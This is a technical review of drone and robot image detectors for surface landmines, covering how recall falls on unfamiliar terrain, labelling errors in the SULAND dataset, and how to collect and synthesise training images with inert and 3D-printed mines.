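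The new images came from nearby. Binghamton University (2026) reports that the researchers placed mines in different parts of its Nature Preserve. Red Sky Alliance describes new locations and cameras, but says the performance was "on a university campus". Recall fell by about 70 percentage points even though the country, climate and mine type stayed the same.

The test does not separate the effects of new ground and new cameras. It also introduced new targets, because the separate collection included 3D-printed replicas as well as the inert mine. The replicas are unlikely to explain the fall, since the model found them at least as well as the inert mine. Rock-Torcivia gives precision and recall of 75% to 80% for replicas and 60% to 70% for the inert mine. Those figures must come from a different test or different settings, because a detector that finds at least 60% of each kind would find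 at least 60% of the two together, not 24%.

On unfamiliar images, the COCO model's precision was 6 points higher, but it missed 10 more of every 100 mines. Red Sky Alliance rates it as modestly better, but in a search for mines the extra misses matter more than the gain in precision.

Karwandyar and colleagues propose the method for a first pass over suspected land, where finding a few mines from a scattered group may be enough to mark the area as hazardous. This is reasonable when many mines remain. A full PFM-1 casing holds 72 mines, and a detector with an independent 24% chance of finding each one would almost certainly find several. If only five mines remained, it would miss all of them 25% of the time, and the COCO model, with a 14% chance per mine, would miss all of them 47% of the time. Real misses are also not independent, because long grass or flat light can hide every mine in a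 field at once.

Models in other fields also often lose accuracy on new data. Rock-Torcivia cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms for radiology, 81% of which were less accurate on external data. Pingel told her that, "over and over again", a model is expected to reach 80% or 90% and then fails in use.

### From Italy to Pennsylvania

The SULAND dataset allows a test across countries. For *Deep Learning-Based Real-Time Detection of Surface Landmines Using Optical Imaging*, Vivoli, Bertini and Capineri (2024) mounted an iPhone 13 Pro on a demining robot and filmed PFM-1 and PMA-2 mines on Italian grass and gravel. They trained two small versions of YOLOv8, which missed at most 1.6% of the mines in Italian test images, but about a third of their detections were false alarms.

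Franklin & Marshall College in Pennsylvania recorded another ten videos, which served as the out-of-distribution test. The grass there was often longer and sometimes hid part of a mine. The PFM-1s were a different shade of green, and some of the PMA-2s were blue, whereas all those in the Italian videos were green. Vivoli and colleagues write that both models struggled with these videos, but give no score.

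Lekhak and colleagues later measured the loss and found that a large part of it came from an error in the labels. A label file refers to each type of mine by a number. In the Italian files 0 meant PFM-1 and 1 meant PMA-2, but in the American files the numbers were reversed. When a detector perfectly located and correctly identified a PFM-1 in an American image, the scoring software recorded a false PFM-1 and a missed PMA-2.

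To find out how much this mattered, they trained five sizes of YOLOv8 on the original labels and again on labels they had revised by hand. They then scored the results on the American images against different versions of the labels:

| Labels used for training | Labels used for scoring | Mean mAP@50 on American images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 10.1% |
| Original | Original, with the class numbers corrected | 35.0% |
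| Original | Revised | 38.4% |
| Revised | Revised | 42.9% |

The first two rows use the same detections. Correcting the class numbers alone raised the score by 25 points, about three-quarters of the total rise from 10.1% to 42.9%. The other corrections and the retraining account for the rest. Anyone who trusted the 10.1% would have thought the detectors nearly useless in the United States, largely because of a numbering error.

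The Italian labels had other faults. Some boxes stayed for several frames after the mine had left the picture, and some mines were visible well before their labels began. In the training images alone, Lekhak and colleagues added 3,134 boxes and removed 1,930. Three reviewers checked each change and decided by majority. When the researchers treated the original Italian labels as a detector's output and scored them against the revised ones, precision was 62.1% and recall was 51.1%.

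Bad test labels can also give a good detector a low score. On the Italian test images, models trained on the revised labels scored 87.5% against the revised labels but only 43.0% against the original ones. Models trained on the original labels scored 69.4% against the original labels. They had evidently learned some of the labellers' habits as well as what the mines look like.

A team that gets a very low score on new ground should therefore check some of the detections marked wrong before blaming the terrain. It can also score the detector again with all mine types merged into one class. Swapped class numbers do not affect that score, and in a survey, finding a mine matters more than naming its type correctly.

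### Thirty-five detectors on the same test

Detection was still substantially worse on unfamiliar ground after the corrections. Lekhak and colleagues trained 35 detector configurations from nine families on the revised Italian images and tested each on images from Italy and the United States. All 35 scored lower on the American images. Median recall was 0.82 in Italy and 0.35 in the United States, and only four configurations found more than half of the American mines.

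The table gives nine of the 35. Each pair of values shows the Italian result first and the American result second:

| Detector | Parameters (millions) | mAP@50 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 9 | 0.908 → 0.470 | 0.847 → 0.397 | 0.918 → 0.459 |
| YOLO11-Large | 25 | 0.906 → 0.529 | 0.843 → 0.430 | 0.900 → 0.537 |
| YOLO26-Nano | 2 | 0.874 → 0.235 | 0.785 → 0.194 | 0.912 → 0.495 |
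| RT-DETR-XLarge | 65 | 0.788 → 0.187 | 0.702 → 0.184 | 0.928 → 0.540 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 43 | 0.851 → 0.723 | 0.750 → 0.599 | 0.925 → 0.785 |
| D-FINE-Large | 31 | 0.777 → 0.569 | 0.726 → 0.537 | 0.939 → 0.941 |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 62 | 0.779 → 0.449 | 0.764 → 0.361 | 0.911 → 0.978 |
| RF-DETR-Base | 32 | 0.848 → 0.600 | 0.794 → 0.468 | 0.922 → 0.746 |
| RF-DETR-Large | 135 | 0.880 → 0.799 | 0.805 → 0.675 | 0.932 → 0.883 |

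The Italian scores are a poor guide to choosing a detector for the United States. YOLOv12-Small had the highest mAP@50 in Italy but ranked fifteenth in the United States. D-FINE-Large ranked third from last in Italy but fifth in the United States. Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, a design from 2015, rose from twenty-sixth to third.

D-FINE-XLarge shows a more extreme version of the pattern seen in the Binghamton models. Its precision rose to 0.978 on the American images, so nearly every box it drew contained a mine, but its recall fell by more than half and it missed almost two-thirds of the mines. Other detectors lost precision as well as recall. More than half of YOLOv12-Small's detections on the American images were wrong, but a reviewer would notice that.

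Larger models were not reliably better. D-FINE-XLarge has twice as many parameters as D-FINE-Large but did worse on the American images, and the larger of the two RT-DETR models also did worse than the smaller one. The YOLO11 models ranked, from best to worst by American mAP@50, Large, Small, XLarge, Nano, Medium. YOLO26 was the only YOLO family in which each step up in size improved the American score.

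Lekhak and colleagues suggest several design features that might explain why RF-DETR-Large and Faster R-CNN held up, but they did not test them separately. RF-DETR is built on DINOv2, a general-purpose image network trained on unlabelled photographs, and the Large version uses a bigger DINOv2 than the Base version. This broad visual training may have helped, but Faster R-CNN did well without it. Image resolution does not explain both results either, because Faster R-CNN received larger images than the YOLO models and RF-DETR received smaller ones. The researchers also trained the detector families differently. They trained each configuration only once, so a gap of a few points between two detectors may be chance.

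The more robust detectors are slower. On an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, RF-DETR-Large processed 22 images a second and YOLOv12-Small processed 401. The difference is seldom decisive when a team analyses its images after the flight, because even at 22 images a second, 10,000 tiles take less than eight minutes, though a laptop in the field would need longer.

### Lowering the threshold

A lower confidence threshold may recover part of the lost recall. Lekhak and colleagues set each detector's threshold at the value that gave the best F1 score on Italian validation images. An operator with no test images from the deployment terrain would have to do something similar. If a detector gives mines lower scores on unfamiliar ground, many of those mines will fall below a threshold that suited the training terrain.

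The mAP@50 score gives a rough idea of how many more mines a detector could find at a lower threshold. Since precision is never above 1, average precision cannot be much higher than the detector's highest recall at any threshold. RF-DETR-Large has an American mAP@50 of 0.799, so it should be able to find roughly 80% of the mines or more, compared with 67.5% at the Italian threshold. YOLOv12-Small should reach at least about 47%, compared with 39.7%. For RT-DETR-XLarge the two values are almost the same, 18.7% and 18.4%, so its score does not show that a lower threshold would find many more mines.

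Lowering the detector's confidence threshold finds more mines but also produces more false alarms, and mAP@50 does not show how many. Without labelled images from the new ground, the operator cannot tell how far to lower the threshold.

### What else changed between the two countries

Terrain, viewpoint and the mines all changed at once, so the share of the loss due to soil or grass alone is unknown. Markers may also have contributed. Seven of the Italian videos had flags or other artificial markers attached to PMA-2s or near them. Lekhak and colleagues redrew the boxes to exclude these markers but left them in the images, so a detector could still have learned to use them.

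Mines are also more common in the American frames. About 81% of them contain a mine, compared with 27% of the Italian test frames, and there are about three times as many mines per frame. This makes the American precision higher than it would be in a real survey, where most frames are empty. If YOLOv12-Small raised false alarms at its American rate per frame but mines were only as common as in the Italian test, its precision would be about 0.22 instead of 0.46. A minefield photographed from the air would normally have far fewer mines per frame than either set.

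The comparison also lacks a control. None of the 35 detectors trained on American images, so we don't know how well a detector would do on these videos if it had seen similar ground before. Mines in long grass are hard to find anywhere, and some of the loss may reflect that difficulty more than unfamiliar ground. But RF-DETR-Large scored 0.799 without any American training images, so the difficulty of the videos can explain at most part of YOLOv12-Small's low score of 0.470.

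The figures are only indirect evidence of how well the detectors would work in drone surveys. The camera was a phone on a ground robot, which filmed mines at an angle and from changing distances, whereas a survey drone films straight down from a nearly constant height. The 4,436 American frames also come from just ten videos, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Using ten videos from another state or month might change the ranking of the detectors.

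Geographical distance seems to be a poor predictor of how much recall a detector loses. RF-DETR-Large lost 13 points between Italy and Pennsylvania, while the two Binghamton models lost about 70 on one campus. The detectors, cameras and training images all differed, so the comparison doesn't show that the Pennsylvania videos were the easier test. But a site shouldn't be treated as familiar just because it is close to the training ground.

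Researchers cannot yet repeat the cross-country test on other public datasets. Of those that Lekhak and colleagues list, only SULAND has a formal split between places. Another set has 390 drone images of POM-2 and POM-3 mines, taken from 2.5, 5 and 10 metres to compare flight heights. MineInsight, recorded by a ground robot, has 15 types of mine and 20 harmless objects that resemble mines or clutter the scene, but no formal split between places. Researchers could train on one dataset and test on another if the two share a type of mine.

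### No recall figure for live ordnance

No published study appears to have trained a detector on farmland in one country and measured its recall against live ordnance in another. The closest studies each did only part of this. In *Landmine Detection with a Mobile Application*, Kunichik trained a phone app on replicas and reports 89% recall on images of actual landmines. Recognising mines in a set of photographs is easier than searching a field from the air, where nearly all the images are empty and the mines are small.

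Baur's team has taken its drones to Ukraine several times, according to Scientific American. James Madison University's *Drones and AI Are New Recruits in Battle Against Landmines* (2024) reports that a trial there identified antitank mines, grenades and projectiles. Norwegian People's Aid has collected 17,600 confirmed points in Ukraine. Both show that a detector can find real ordnance on a battlefield, but neither gives the number of visible items it missed or its rate of false alarms.

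On live ground, that number is usually known only after a clearance team has searched the whole area. Even then, the count must exclude mines that were not visible on the day of the flight, and someone must have kept the original photographs, the detector's output and the position of every mine removed.

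## Collecting representative images with inert mines

A team that cannot get reliably labelled photographs of live minefields can lay inert mines on safe land that resembles the deployment terrain. It then knows where every mine is, including those hidden by grass. However, the images are only useful to the extent that the site resembles a real minefield, and most mistakes are made while preparing the site, before the drone flies.

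### Choosing the ground and the ordnance

The plots should have the soil colour, stones, plants, slope and debris of the deployment terrain. One field seldom has them all, so several small plots some distance apart usually work better than a large one. Each plot needs a clearance record or a history that rules out contamination, because people will walk over it for days and push objects into the soil. The team may have to ask the farmer to leave a strip uncut for a season before the first flight.

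The collection team also needs a source of debris. Malizia, Hamesse and colleagues (2025) placed drinks cans, glass jars, crushed plastic bottles, crisp packets and a sponge among the mines in *MineInsight*. To make a scene resemble a former front line, the team can get shell fragments and similar scrap from a clearance organisation, which first checks that they contain no explosive.

Local survey and clearance records show which ordnance to lay out. Colour matters as well as type, since the PFM-1 exists in both green and brown. Small mines need at least as many placements as large ones because they are harder to detect, and a good average score can hide poor results on them. Gallagher, Oughton and Košecká (2025), in *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion*, trained three versions of YOLO on AMLID. Antitank mines make up 79% of the labelled mines in the test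 images. The mean mAP@50 was 67.5% for plastic antitank mines and 19.0% for plastic antipersonnel mines.

### Inert mines, training mines and 3D prints

Real mine bodies give the most faithful images, but they are scarce. Even the Oklahoma field got its PFM-1s as a gift from two other researchers, according to *An Accessible Seeded Field for Humanitarian Mine Action Research* by Baur, Steinberg and colleagues.

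Harvey and LeBrun (2023), in *Computer Vision Detection of Explosive Ordnance*, describe how they made copies of a munition from a single real example. They wanted a detector for the 9N235, a cluster submunition common in Ukraine. Their teams travelled to a military disposal centre in Europe, photographed one inert 9N235 about 200 times on a turntable, and built a 3D model accurate to less than a millimetre. They used the model to print hollow plastic copies, which they finished by hand. Using copies means disposal specialists do not have to risk removing explosive from more submunitions.

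| Target | Access | Cost | Likeness in a drone photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert mine | Through an army, police force or demining organisation, usually in small numbers | Mostly staff time for travel, permits and certification | Real shape, material and wear |
| Factory-made training mine | Much the same | Much the same | Real shape, but with deliberate markings |
| Painted 3D print | Open to anyone with a printer and an accurate model | High for the first copy if nobody has a model, low for later ones | Accurate outline; colour and gloss depend on the finish |

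From 10 metres, a pixel covers about a quarter of a centimetre, so images show the outline, colour, gloss and shadow of a 3D-printed mine but not the fine ridges left by the printer. A hollow print is lighter than a real mine and may rest on top of grass that a real mine would press down, but filling the print with sand corrects this.

There is little evidence on how well replicas stand in for real mines. Harvey and LeBrun's test set had 2,099 labelled submunitions, 727 of them in pictures of real inert examples only and 606 in pictures of replicas only. Most of the others were in pictures showing both. The detector found 2,076 and raised 63 false alarms, but these totals combine the two kinds, so we can't tell whether it found both equally well. *Deep Learning-Based Camouflage Detection for Anti-Personnel Mine Identification in Natural Environments* (Marin and Marin, 2026) used only green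 3D prints of the PFM-1. Its model marked 94.9% of the pixels belonging to the prints, but this doesn't measure how well it detects real mines. The Binghamton model found replicas at least as easily as the inert mine, so recall measured on replicas may be too high.

A team with few inert mines can train mainly on prints and keep some of the inert mines for testing. It should report recall separately for prints and inert mines.

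### A day on the plot

1. Fly over the empty plot at every height planned for the survey. These pictures show the same soil and plants as the later ones, so a detector cannot learn to recognise the plot instead of the mines.
2. Draw random positions on a map for the mines and for at least as many harmless objects. People who choose positions by eye tend to space things evenly and avoid nettles and ditches.
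3. Lay out the mines as they would lie after use, some of them tilted, half covered, deep in grass or next to debris.
4. Record each mine's position, type, colour, tilt and date of placement, and estimate how much of it is hidden. Take a close-up photograph.
5. Wait until the trampled grass has recovered. Leave some mines out for months.
6. Fly in the morning, at noon and in late afternoon, in sunshine and under cloud.
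7. Collect everything and count it against the list. A forgotten replica can cause a real emergency call, so the police should know about the work in advance.

A mine's position depends on how it got there. Harvey and LeBrun observe that a 9N235 often lodges in soft ground with its six black tail fins pointing up, and that some or all of the fins may break off. Someone placing printed copies by hand would probably lay them flat, with their fins intact. For mines that scatter from the air, throwing the copies gives more natural angles than placing them.

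The recorded positions do not have to be exact. Baur and colleagues used a satellite receiver accurate to 5 centimetres for the reference points on the Oklahoma field. In an image taken from 10 metres, 5 centimetres is about 18 pixels, less than half the width of a PFM-1. A labeller can use positions this accurate to tell which mine is where, but not to draw the box around it.

### Height, light and background

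The training flights should use the same camera and heights as the survey. In Gallagher and colleagues' tests, mAP@50 for plastic antipersonnel mines fell from 44.7% at 5 metres to 17.3% at 10 metres and 7.1% at 20 metres. For plastic antitank mines, it fell from 89.1% on the lowest flights to 49.6% on the highest. These averages include thermal images and blends of colour and thermal. The colour camera had a very wide lens and only 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, so a sharper camera should do better from the same height.

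Results also varied with season and time of day. At the same site in Kansas, the average over the four classes of mine was 50.8% on January afternoons and 29.3% at noon in May. Plants, shadows and temperature all changed between those flights, so the cause is uncertain. Once the mines are in place, flights at other hours take little extra work.

Background images are also easy to collect. From a height of 10 metres, a tile of 640 by 640 pixels covers a square about 1.75 metres wide, so one hectare of empty ground gives about 3,300 tiles without overlap. The team should fly over at least one hectare of each kind of terrain, including rubbish heaps, burnt patches and anything else likely to cause false alarms.

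Someone must then check that the background images contain no mines. In SULAND, Lekhak and colleagues found visible mines in more than 1,000 training frames originally labelled as background. After their corrections, 72% of the training frames contain no mine, still a far smaller share than in a real survey.

### Finding and removing false cues

A false cue is anything that accompanies the mines in the training images but not in a minefield. An in-distribution test will not reveal it, but a team can look for it in three ways:

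- photograph the suspected cue without a mine and count the false alarms;
- hide the cue in pictures of mines and measure how far recall drops;
- paste a patch of nearby ground over the whole mine and see whether the detector still draws a box there.

According to Fenix Insight's *U-PFM-1*, this training version of the PFM-1 has a large Cyrillic У cut out of its wing and a white-painted metal band around its fuze. Both are obvious cues that a detector could learn. If the letter is 2 centimetres high, it spans about 7 pixels from 10 metres but only about 2 from 40 metres, so the risk is greatest in low flights and close-up phone pictures. To test whether the detector relies on the letter, the team can cover the letter with tape that matches the mine's green and photograph the mine again in the same spot. The team can remove both cues by filling the hole and repainting the filling and the band.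 If the owner forbids that, removable putty may do. Retouching the photographs is a poorer solution, because the retouched patch can become a cue itself.

Flags and stickers help people find the mines again, but the detector can also use them to find the mines. Drawing the box around only the mine, as Lekhak and colleagues did, does not prevent this, because the network also processes the surrounding pixels.

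It is safer to remove the markers before the flight that collects the images. For MineInsight, the researchers put a printed square marker at each target and drove their robot along the track once to measure the positions. They then recorded the dataset in separate runs, and software transferred the measured positions to the new images. A drone team can do the same with two flights.

Baur and colleagues marked buried items on the Oklahoma field with wooden popsicle sticks, which do not disturb a magnetometer but would be visible to a colour camera. At the field's resolution of 0.21 centimetres per pixel, a stick 11 centimetres long would span about 50 pixels, so a detector could learn to recognise the sticks instead of the mines. If the sticks have to stay, the team should put identical ones where there is no mine.

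Digging leaves loose, dark soil around a half-buried mine, and footprints lead to it. For this reason, the Oklahoma field has control holes, which the researchers dug and refilled empty. A team collecting colour images can dig one empty hole for every mine it digs in, and walk to as many empty spots as mined ones. A few weeks of rain and regrowth remove most of the remaining traces. If mines were laid recently on the deployment terrain, however, the images should include some fresh soil, because there it is real evidence of a mine.

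An easy way to test whether a detector relies on clean paint is to photograph the same inert mines before and after coating them with mud. Mud, scratches and months outdoors also make the mines look more realistic. Painting some of the harmless objects with the same paint helps too, because colour alone then doesn't identify a mine. Harvey and LeBrun did something similar by including lookalike objects made of the same material as their replica mines in a test scene, and the detector flagged none of the lookalikes.

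### Labelling partly hidden mines

Lekhak and colleagues' rules for relabelling SULAND work for drone images too:

- Label a mine if enough of it is visible to tell which type it is.
- Fit the box tightly around the visible part, without guessing where the hidden outline runs.
- Use neighbouring frames to settle what an object is, but do not label it in a frame where it is unrecognisable.
- Treat similar views alike, so that the same half-covered mine does not gain and lose its label from one frame to the next.
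- Use the same class numbers in every file.

When the team knows all the positions, the log may show that a sliver of green plastic is a mine even though it is too small to identify in the image. Without a box, it trains the detector to treat such slivers as background. Some software can skip marked areas during training and scoring. If the team's software cannot, the team can leave the tile out of training. Either way, the mine should stay in the log so the team can count how many mines were invisible to the camera.

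Li (2021), in *Effects of Target Classification on AI-Based Unexploded Ordnance Detection Performance*, labelled 1,225 photographs twice, once with tight bounding boxes and once with boxes about twice the size of the object. The tight boxes took about 5 hours to draw and the loose ones 1.5. Average precision was 0.904 with tight boxes and 0.895 with loose ones, a negligible difference. But Li tested each detector against labels drawn in the same style as its training labels. If a loose box encloses a tight label and has twice its area, their overlap is exactly 0.5, the minimum for a hit. A looser box would count as a miss, so a team should not mix the two styles.

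A second person should check the labels. For *AMLID*, another annotator checked a random 10% of the images. A team that has recorded the position of every mine can do better by listing and checking every photograph in which a mine should appear but has no box.

### Dividing the images by site

The team should decide which sites are for testing before cutting the photographs into tiles. Suppose a drone flies at 3 metres per second and films 30 frames per second, and each frame covers 10 metres of ground in the direction of flight. The drone moves 10 centimetres between frames, so neighbouring frames share 99% of their ground. If software then assigns 80% of the frames to training at random, a test frame has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one neighbour in the training set, which means the detector has already been trained on nearly the same image.

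Ordinary survey photographs cause the same problem. With 80% overlap along the flight line and 75% between lines, each mine appears in about 20 photographs, so a random split will almost certainly put some photographs of the same mine in the training set and others in the test set.

SULAND keeps each video sequence whole, with 34 folders for training, 5 for validation and 6 for testing, and Marin and Marin separated their images by scene. Both methods keep near-identical frames out of different sets, but two videos or scenes may still show the same field on the same afternoon, so holding back a whole site for testing is stricter. If the team has several bodies of each mine type, it should hold some back too, since a detector might learn the scratches on a particular one.

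### What existing collections offer

Before laying out any inert mines, a team should check what others have already photographed. Most public collections show staged scenes, but images of real ground in Ukraine also exist. According to the United Nations Development Programme's *AI for demining* (2025), about 50 people processed some 30,000 of these images at a two-day event the agency supported in Kyiv in July 2025. The images came from the HALO Trust, a demining charity, and UADamage, a Ukrainian technology company.

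| Collection | Targets | Ground | Camera | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma field, at Pawnee | 150 items, most of them buried | One location, silty soil | Drone at 12 m | Repeated flights over up to a year |
| AMLID | 21 mine types, all on the surface | One site in Kansas | Drone at 5, 10, 15 and 20 m | January and May |
| MineInsight | 15 mine types, 20 harmless objects | Three leaf-covered tracks, each about 15 m long | Ground robot | One overcast autumn campaign |
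| Ukrainian field images | Explosive hazards among scrap and debris | Places where HALO and UADamage worked | Drone | Before July 2025 |

Baur and colleagues first laid out the Oklahoma field in March 2023 and moved it to a permanent site 150 metres away that June. Its 150 positions, arranged in 6 columns and 25 rows, hold ordnance, clutter and control holes at depths of up to 20 centimetres. In one series, five nearly identical hand grenades lie on the surface and at 2, 4, 6 and 8 centimetres. This design is excellent for comparing sensors but less useful for a detector that uses colour images, because only about 30 items on a plot remain visible after burial. Images from flights made just before burial show all the items on the surface.

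The researchers grouped the items into columns largely by class, and one column holds only antipersonnel mines. Anyone dividing these images into training and test areas should therefore cut across the columns, or a whole class may end up in only one of the two areas. Outside teams can apply to test their own equipment there if they accept that all the data will be public, according to the Demining Research Community's *Seeded Minefield*.

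AMLID has 12,078 images but only 1,098 distinct frames, because it includes 11 versions of each frame, ranging from pure colour through blends to pure thermal. Splitting the files at random would put versions of the same frame in both the training and test sets. About 84% of the training images are from May. The test images contain 11 mines each on average, so they give little idea of how many false alarms a detector would raise over empty ground.

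MineInsight has about 38,000 colour frames. The colour camera failed on the third track, so the frames all show the same 26 mines on two tracks, filmed in a single afternoon from a robot's arm. The dataset's strength is that its scenes are cluttered. The researchers trained YOLOv8 on SULAND, but it did not detect mines reliably in MineInsight's images, even with extensive augmentation (random changes to the training images). They attribute this to MineInsight's vegetation, harmless objects and wider range of mines.

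The Ukrainian images come closest to real deployment terrain. An earlier labelling event used pictures from field tests by UNDP, HALO and UADamage. At the July event, the team Mine Watch AI won $2,000 for the most accurate model, but UNDP does not report its recall. The image labels are also less certain than those of a staged scene unless somebody checked them on the ground.

### A plan for 36 conditions

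If a team expects three soils, three states of vegetation, two seasons and two flight heights, it has 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 conditions to cover. Placing each of five mine types ten times in every condition would give 36 × 50 = 1,800 views of a mine.

The drone can photograph each layout from both heights, so the second height requires no extra placements. The team needs nine plots, one for each combination of soil and vegetation, and lays out 50 mines on each plot in both seasons. That makes 18 visits and 900 placements. If placing and recording a mine takes five minutes, 50 mines take just over four hours, and each visit fills a day. The team also needs 50 mine bodies. If it had only two of each type, it would need five layouts per visit, or 90 in all.

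At Li's pace of about 15 seconds per image, drawing one tight box for each of the 1,800 views takes seven to eight hours. Each mine appears in about 20 overlapping photographs, and labelling every appearance would take about 150 hours. Labelling three photographs of each mine, taken from different angles, is a reasonable compromise and would take about 22 hours.

Testing requires plots separate from those used for training. Adding one test plot for each soil, and visiting it in both seasons with 50 mines each time, adds 6 visits and 300 placements. These plots show how well the detector performs at a new site of a familiar kind, but they do not replace an acceptance test on the deployment terrain.

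Few teams will have 24 field days. A team with fewer can first drop the conditions that will not occur in the survey, such as winter if nobody will fly then. Next, it can drop most of the flights at the greater height, because shrinking the low images can roughly imitate them, though it should keep some real high images for testing. It can also use fewer training placements in tall, dense grass, since many of the mines there will be too hidden to label.

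If that isn't enough, the team can halve the placements or the visits:

| Version of the plan | Visits | Mines placed | Flights | Views to label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan, without the test plots | 18 | 900 | 36 | 1,800 |
| One height | 18 | 900 | 18 | 900 |
| Five placements of each type instead of ten | 18 | 450 | 36 | 900 |
| Each plot in one season only | 9 | 450 | 18 | 900 |

For the last version, the team can use each of the nine plots in only one season, alternating the seasons like the colours of a chessboard. Every soil and every state of vegetation then still appears in both seasons.

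### More sites or more images from each site

Whether to cut placements or plots depends on whether a detector improves more with more images or with more sites. No published study of mines appears to have varied the number of sites while keeping the number of labelled images fixed. The available evidence is indirect and mostly favours variety.

Karwandyar and her colleagues had more than 5,800 photographs of one PFM-1, but recall on separately collected images was at most 24%. A student poster, Smith's *Catching Deadly Butterflies* (2025), describes a PFM-1 model trained only on images with grass backgrounds, which was 90% accurate on grass but did badly on other backgrounds. A model trained on mixed backgrounds was also 90% accurate and worked on all of them. The poster is weak evidence, and the second model may have done better simply because it had more training images.

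Gallagher and colleagues provide the most detailed figures, though all from one site. They trained YOLOv11 on images from a single season and time of day, and tested it on all six combinations of the two. Training on 605 images from January mornings gave an mAP@50 of 85.7%, compared with 81.2% for 2,981 images from May afternoons. Excluding blended copies, the January set had only 55 distinct frames, about a fifth of the 271 in the May set. Quantity may still matter, because the largest of the six sets, from noon in May, gave the best result at 87.9%. Training on several seasons and times of day together improved scores by 1.8% to 9.6%, but the combined sets were also larger.

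On this evidence, it seems better to place fewer mines on each plot than to leave out a soil type or a site. Once the team has three or four training sites, it can check this on its own data by training one detector on all the images from two sites and another on the same number of images spread over all the training sites, then comparing their recall on a site that neither has seen. If the second detector finds clearly more mines, the team should spend the next field day at a new site.

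## Filling gaps with synthetic images and adaptation

Even a team that collects images at several sites will lack some combination of soil, season and mine type. It can fill part of the gap with synthetic images, which software creates or alters, or with *domain adaptation*, which adjusts a detector to the deployment terrain. *Deep Learning Based Domain Adaptation Methods in Remote Sensing* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys adaptation for aerial and satellite images. In its scheme, a method may train on labelled source images alone or add some images from the target, and the remaining target images are for testing only.

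The choice of method depends on what the team has from the deployment terrain:

| Method | Needed from the deployment terrain | Tested on real photographs of ordnance or replicas? |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and scale augmentation | Nothing | Yes, mostly at close range |
| Rendered scenes | Nothing | Yes |
| Broadly pretrained networks | Nothing | Yes, from a ground robot |
| Pasting cut-outs of mines | Unlabelled images | Yes, mixed with rendered scenes |
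| Style transfer | Unlabelled images | Apparently not |
| Adversarial alignment | Unlabelled images | Apparently not |
| Self-training | Unlabelled images | Only indirectly |
| Updating normalisation statistics | Unlabelled images | Apparently not |
| Fine-tuning | A few labelled images | Apparently not across terrains; there are results for vehicles |

### Changing the colour and scale of existing images

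*Augmentation* alters the training images at random during training, and the software adjusts the boxes to match. To imitate a different flight height, a team resizes the images by

scale factor = ground sampling distance in training / ground sampling distance in the survey

Training images taken from 10 metres, at 0.27 centimetres per pixel, have to shrink by half to resemble survey images taken from 20 metres. Standard settings may not shrink them enough. In *Determining the effectiveness of using three-dimensional printing to train computer vision systems*, Kunichik and Tereshchenko (2024) resized images to between 50% and 150% of their original size, YOLOv8's usual range. A PFM-1 that is 44 pixels wide then appears 22 to 66 pixels wide, as if photographed from heights of 7 to 20 metres. Working on military vehicles, Berndt, Christensen and Jochumsen resized images to only 80% to 120%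 in *Generating Synthetic Image Data with Blender to Address Data Scarcity*. That range would cover heights of about 8 to 12.5 metres.

They also changed brightness and contrast by up to 30%, shifted the hue, and added shadows, blur and compression damage. Blur of up to 7 pixels barely affects a mine 44 pixels wide but smears most of one 11 pixels wide, so a team should set the amount of blur according to flight height.

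Colour changes have a more basic limit, because they alter the mine and the ground together. Making an image 30% brighter raises soil with a brightness of 150 to 195 and a mine with a brightness of 100 to 130, so the soil is still one and a half times as bright as the mine. If every training image shows a green mine on grey gravel, no such change will produce a green mine on red earth. Kunichik and Tereshchenko turned 45% of their images grey so that the detector could not rely on colour. This helps with mines of different colours but does not add new types of ground to the training images.

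The experiments used close-up photographs of five types of 3D-printed mine. In an experiment with 500 photographs, using more grey images and *mosaic* augmentation, which combines several images into one, raised recall from 86.6% to 94.6%. If a tenth of the photographs were used for testing, as in the largest experiment, that means about four more mines were detected.

The gain is also weak evidence of how well a detector will work on unfamiliar images. Their final detector, trained with the same kinds of augmentation, had a recall of 98.6% on 402 new images of printed mines and 79.1% on 254 images of real ones. Recall was lowest, at 60%, for the MON-50, whose printed copy was reduced in size and looked least like the original. The photographs of real mines, supplied by deminers, were also taken from closer up than the training images. Extensive augmentation did not make the SULAND-trained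 detector reliable on MineInsight either.

### Rendering mines on artificial ground

Rendering can put any mine on any ground. Harvey and LeBrun rendered more than 10,000 images of the 9N235 submunition in Blender, a free 3D program, and Berndt and colleagues automated much the same process for vehicles. Adapted to mines, it runs as follows:

1. Load a 3D model of the mine and vary its dirt, damage and paint. For the 9N235, this includes breaking off some of the tail fins.
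2. Choose a scene at random, with its own soil, stones and plants.
3. Pick a random spot and find the height of the ground there. Berndt and colleagues sample the surface at 25 points under each vehicle and tilt it to match the slope.
4. Choose the position of the sun, the weather, the lens and the camera height.
5. Render the picture along with a mask of the mine's pixels, from which the software calculates an exact box.
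6. Look through the results and discard impossible scenes.

The camera distance that gives an object the right size in pixels is

distance = object size × focal length in pixels / desired size in pixels

The camera with an 8.8-millimetre lens and 2.4-micrometre pixels has a focal length of 3,667 pixels. For a 12-centimetre PFM-1 to be 22 pixels wide, the virtual camera must be 0.12 × 3,667 / 22 = 20 metres away, the same distance as the real camera.

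*Domain randomisation* varies the soil, plants and light in synthetic images so widely that the deployment terrain should fall somewhere within the range. A team that knows where it will fly can instead model that place. In *Dataset Generation for Aerial Imaging and Object Detection*, a team preparing for a 2025 drone competition modelled the runway and grass of the host airport and put stop signs, mannequins and vehicles on them. For a minefield, survey reports and pictures taken from its edge could guide the modelling, though the team would still have to guess at the plants and rubbish.

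York, Pereira and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of real and synthetic training images for mines in *Evaluating Object Detection Neural Networks for Landmine Detection*. They trained a small YOLOv8 on 1,000 real images and again on 10,000 synthetic ones. The best synthetic set was 90% "UE" (presumably scenes rendered in the Unreal game engine) and 10% "CPL" (presumably pasted cut-outs).

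| Training images | mAP@50 | Recall | Precision | Mines missed per 100 | False alarms per 100 mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real | 0.983 | 0.961 | 0.966 | 4 | 3 |
| 10,000 synthetic | 0.936 | 0.880 | 0.912 | 12 | 8 |

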